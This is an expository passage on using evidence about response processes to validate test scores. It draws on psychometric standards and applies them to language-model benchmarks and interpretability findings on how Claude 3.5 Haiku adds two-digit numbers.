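Conclusions about how people reach their answers need their own evidence. In the United States, three professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Padilla and Benítez (2014) explain in *Validity evidence based on response processes* that the 1999 edition made response processes, meaning what test-takers do to arrive at their answers, an explicit source of evidence. If the use of a score depends on a claim about test-takers' thinking, the *Standards* call for theory or data to support that claim. Testers can ask people how they solved a question, time them or track their eyes.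 Zumbo, Maddox and Care note that the 2014 edition lists response processes among five sources of evidence.

The psychologist Susan Embretson had laid much of the groundwork in 1983. She separated two questions that testers had usually treated as one: how a score relates to other measurements, such as school grades, and which processes, strategies and knowledge produce the answers. She called the second construct representation. Scores can correlate well with grades even if the answers come from processes the test wasn't meant to measure. NAGB's *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a training slide from the board that oversees the main national school tests in the United States, explains that if test makers claim to measure higher-order thinking, they have to show that people aren't just recalling the answers.

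Padilla and Benítez describe a study in which researchers interviewed people about how they understood and answered a questionnaire on family support. The researchers found that people who lived alone used different processes from those who lived with others, so the same score might mean different things in the two groups. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises a similar worry about language models, whose right answers on psychological tests may come from retrieving similar examples in their training data. It adds that ignoring how a model reaches its answers can make a flaw in the test look like a limitation of the model.

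Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 two-digit sums on which a model scores 98%. The evidence we need depends on what we want to conclude:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| It gets about 98% of such sums right | None, if the sums are a fair sample |
| It can add whole numbers | Scores on longer numbers and other formats |
| It adds by carrying | Evidence about its process |
| It reasons about arithmetic | A stated meaning of "reasons", and evidence that its process fits |

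To claim that models have a general ability, we also need to know how their scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate across models, and more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests. Without these correlations, we know that a model solves certain problems, but we have no grounds for treating mathematical reasoning as a single capability that explains why.

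Timing test-takers and asking them for their methods work badly on language models, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows. Researchers can instead use circuit tracing, patching and carefully chosen questions. Yang and Embretson, writing about diagnostic tests, recommend looking at the pattern of answers to questions that require different processes as well as at the total score. For example, half of the 1,000 sums could need a carry. If one model gets 90% of each half right, and another gets 100% of the sums without a carry and 80% of the others, both score 90%. But only the second makes the errors we would expect from a column adder that forgets carries, a pattern that Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't find in GPT-J.

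Testers rarely meet this standard for people. Padilla and Benítez cite one review in which only 1.8% of papers on validity studied response processes, and another in which 14% of validation studies in medicine did. It would be unfair to reject every model score for lacking evidence that most human tests also lack. But testers have some excuse with people, who mostly share the same memory limits and learn arithmetic in similar ways. We can't assume either of a language model, so the missing evidence matters more for models.

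For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a claim that matches the evidence might read: "In a single pass, the model adds two numbers below 100 by combining an estimate of the total with a separately computed last digit. It uses some of the same features for sums in tables and reference lists. The traced examples show no carry and give no reason to expect right answers to much longer sums." Researchers could prove any part of this wrong, for instance by finding a carry in the part of the computation that the attribution graph leaves out. People who adopt the lean concept and people who adopt the sceptic's could disagree about whether to call this reasoning and still expect the same answers from the model on new sums.
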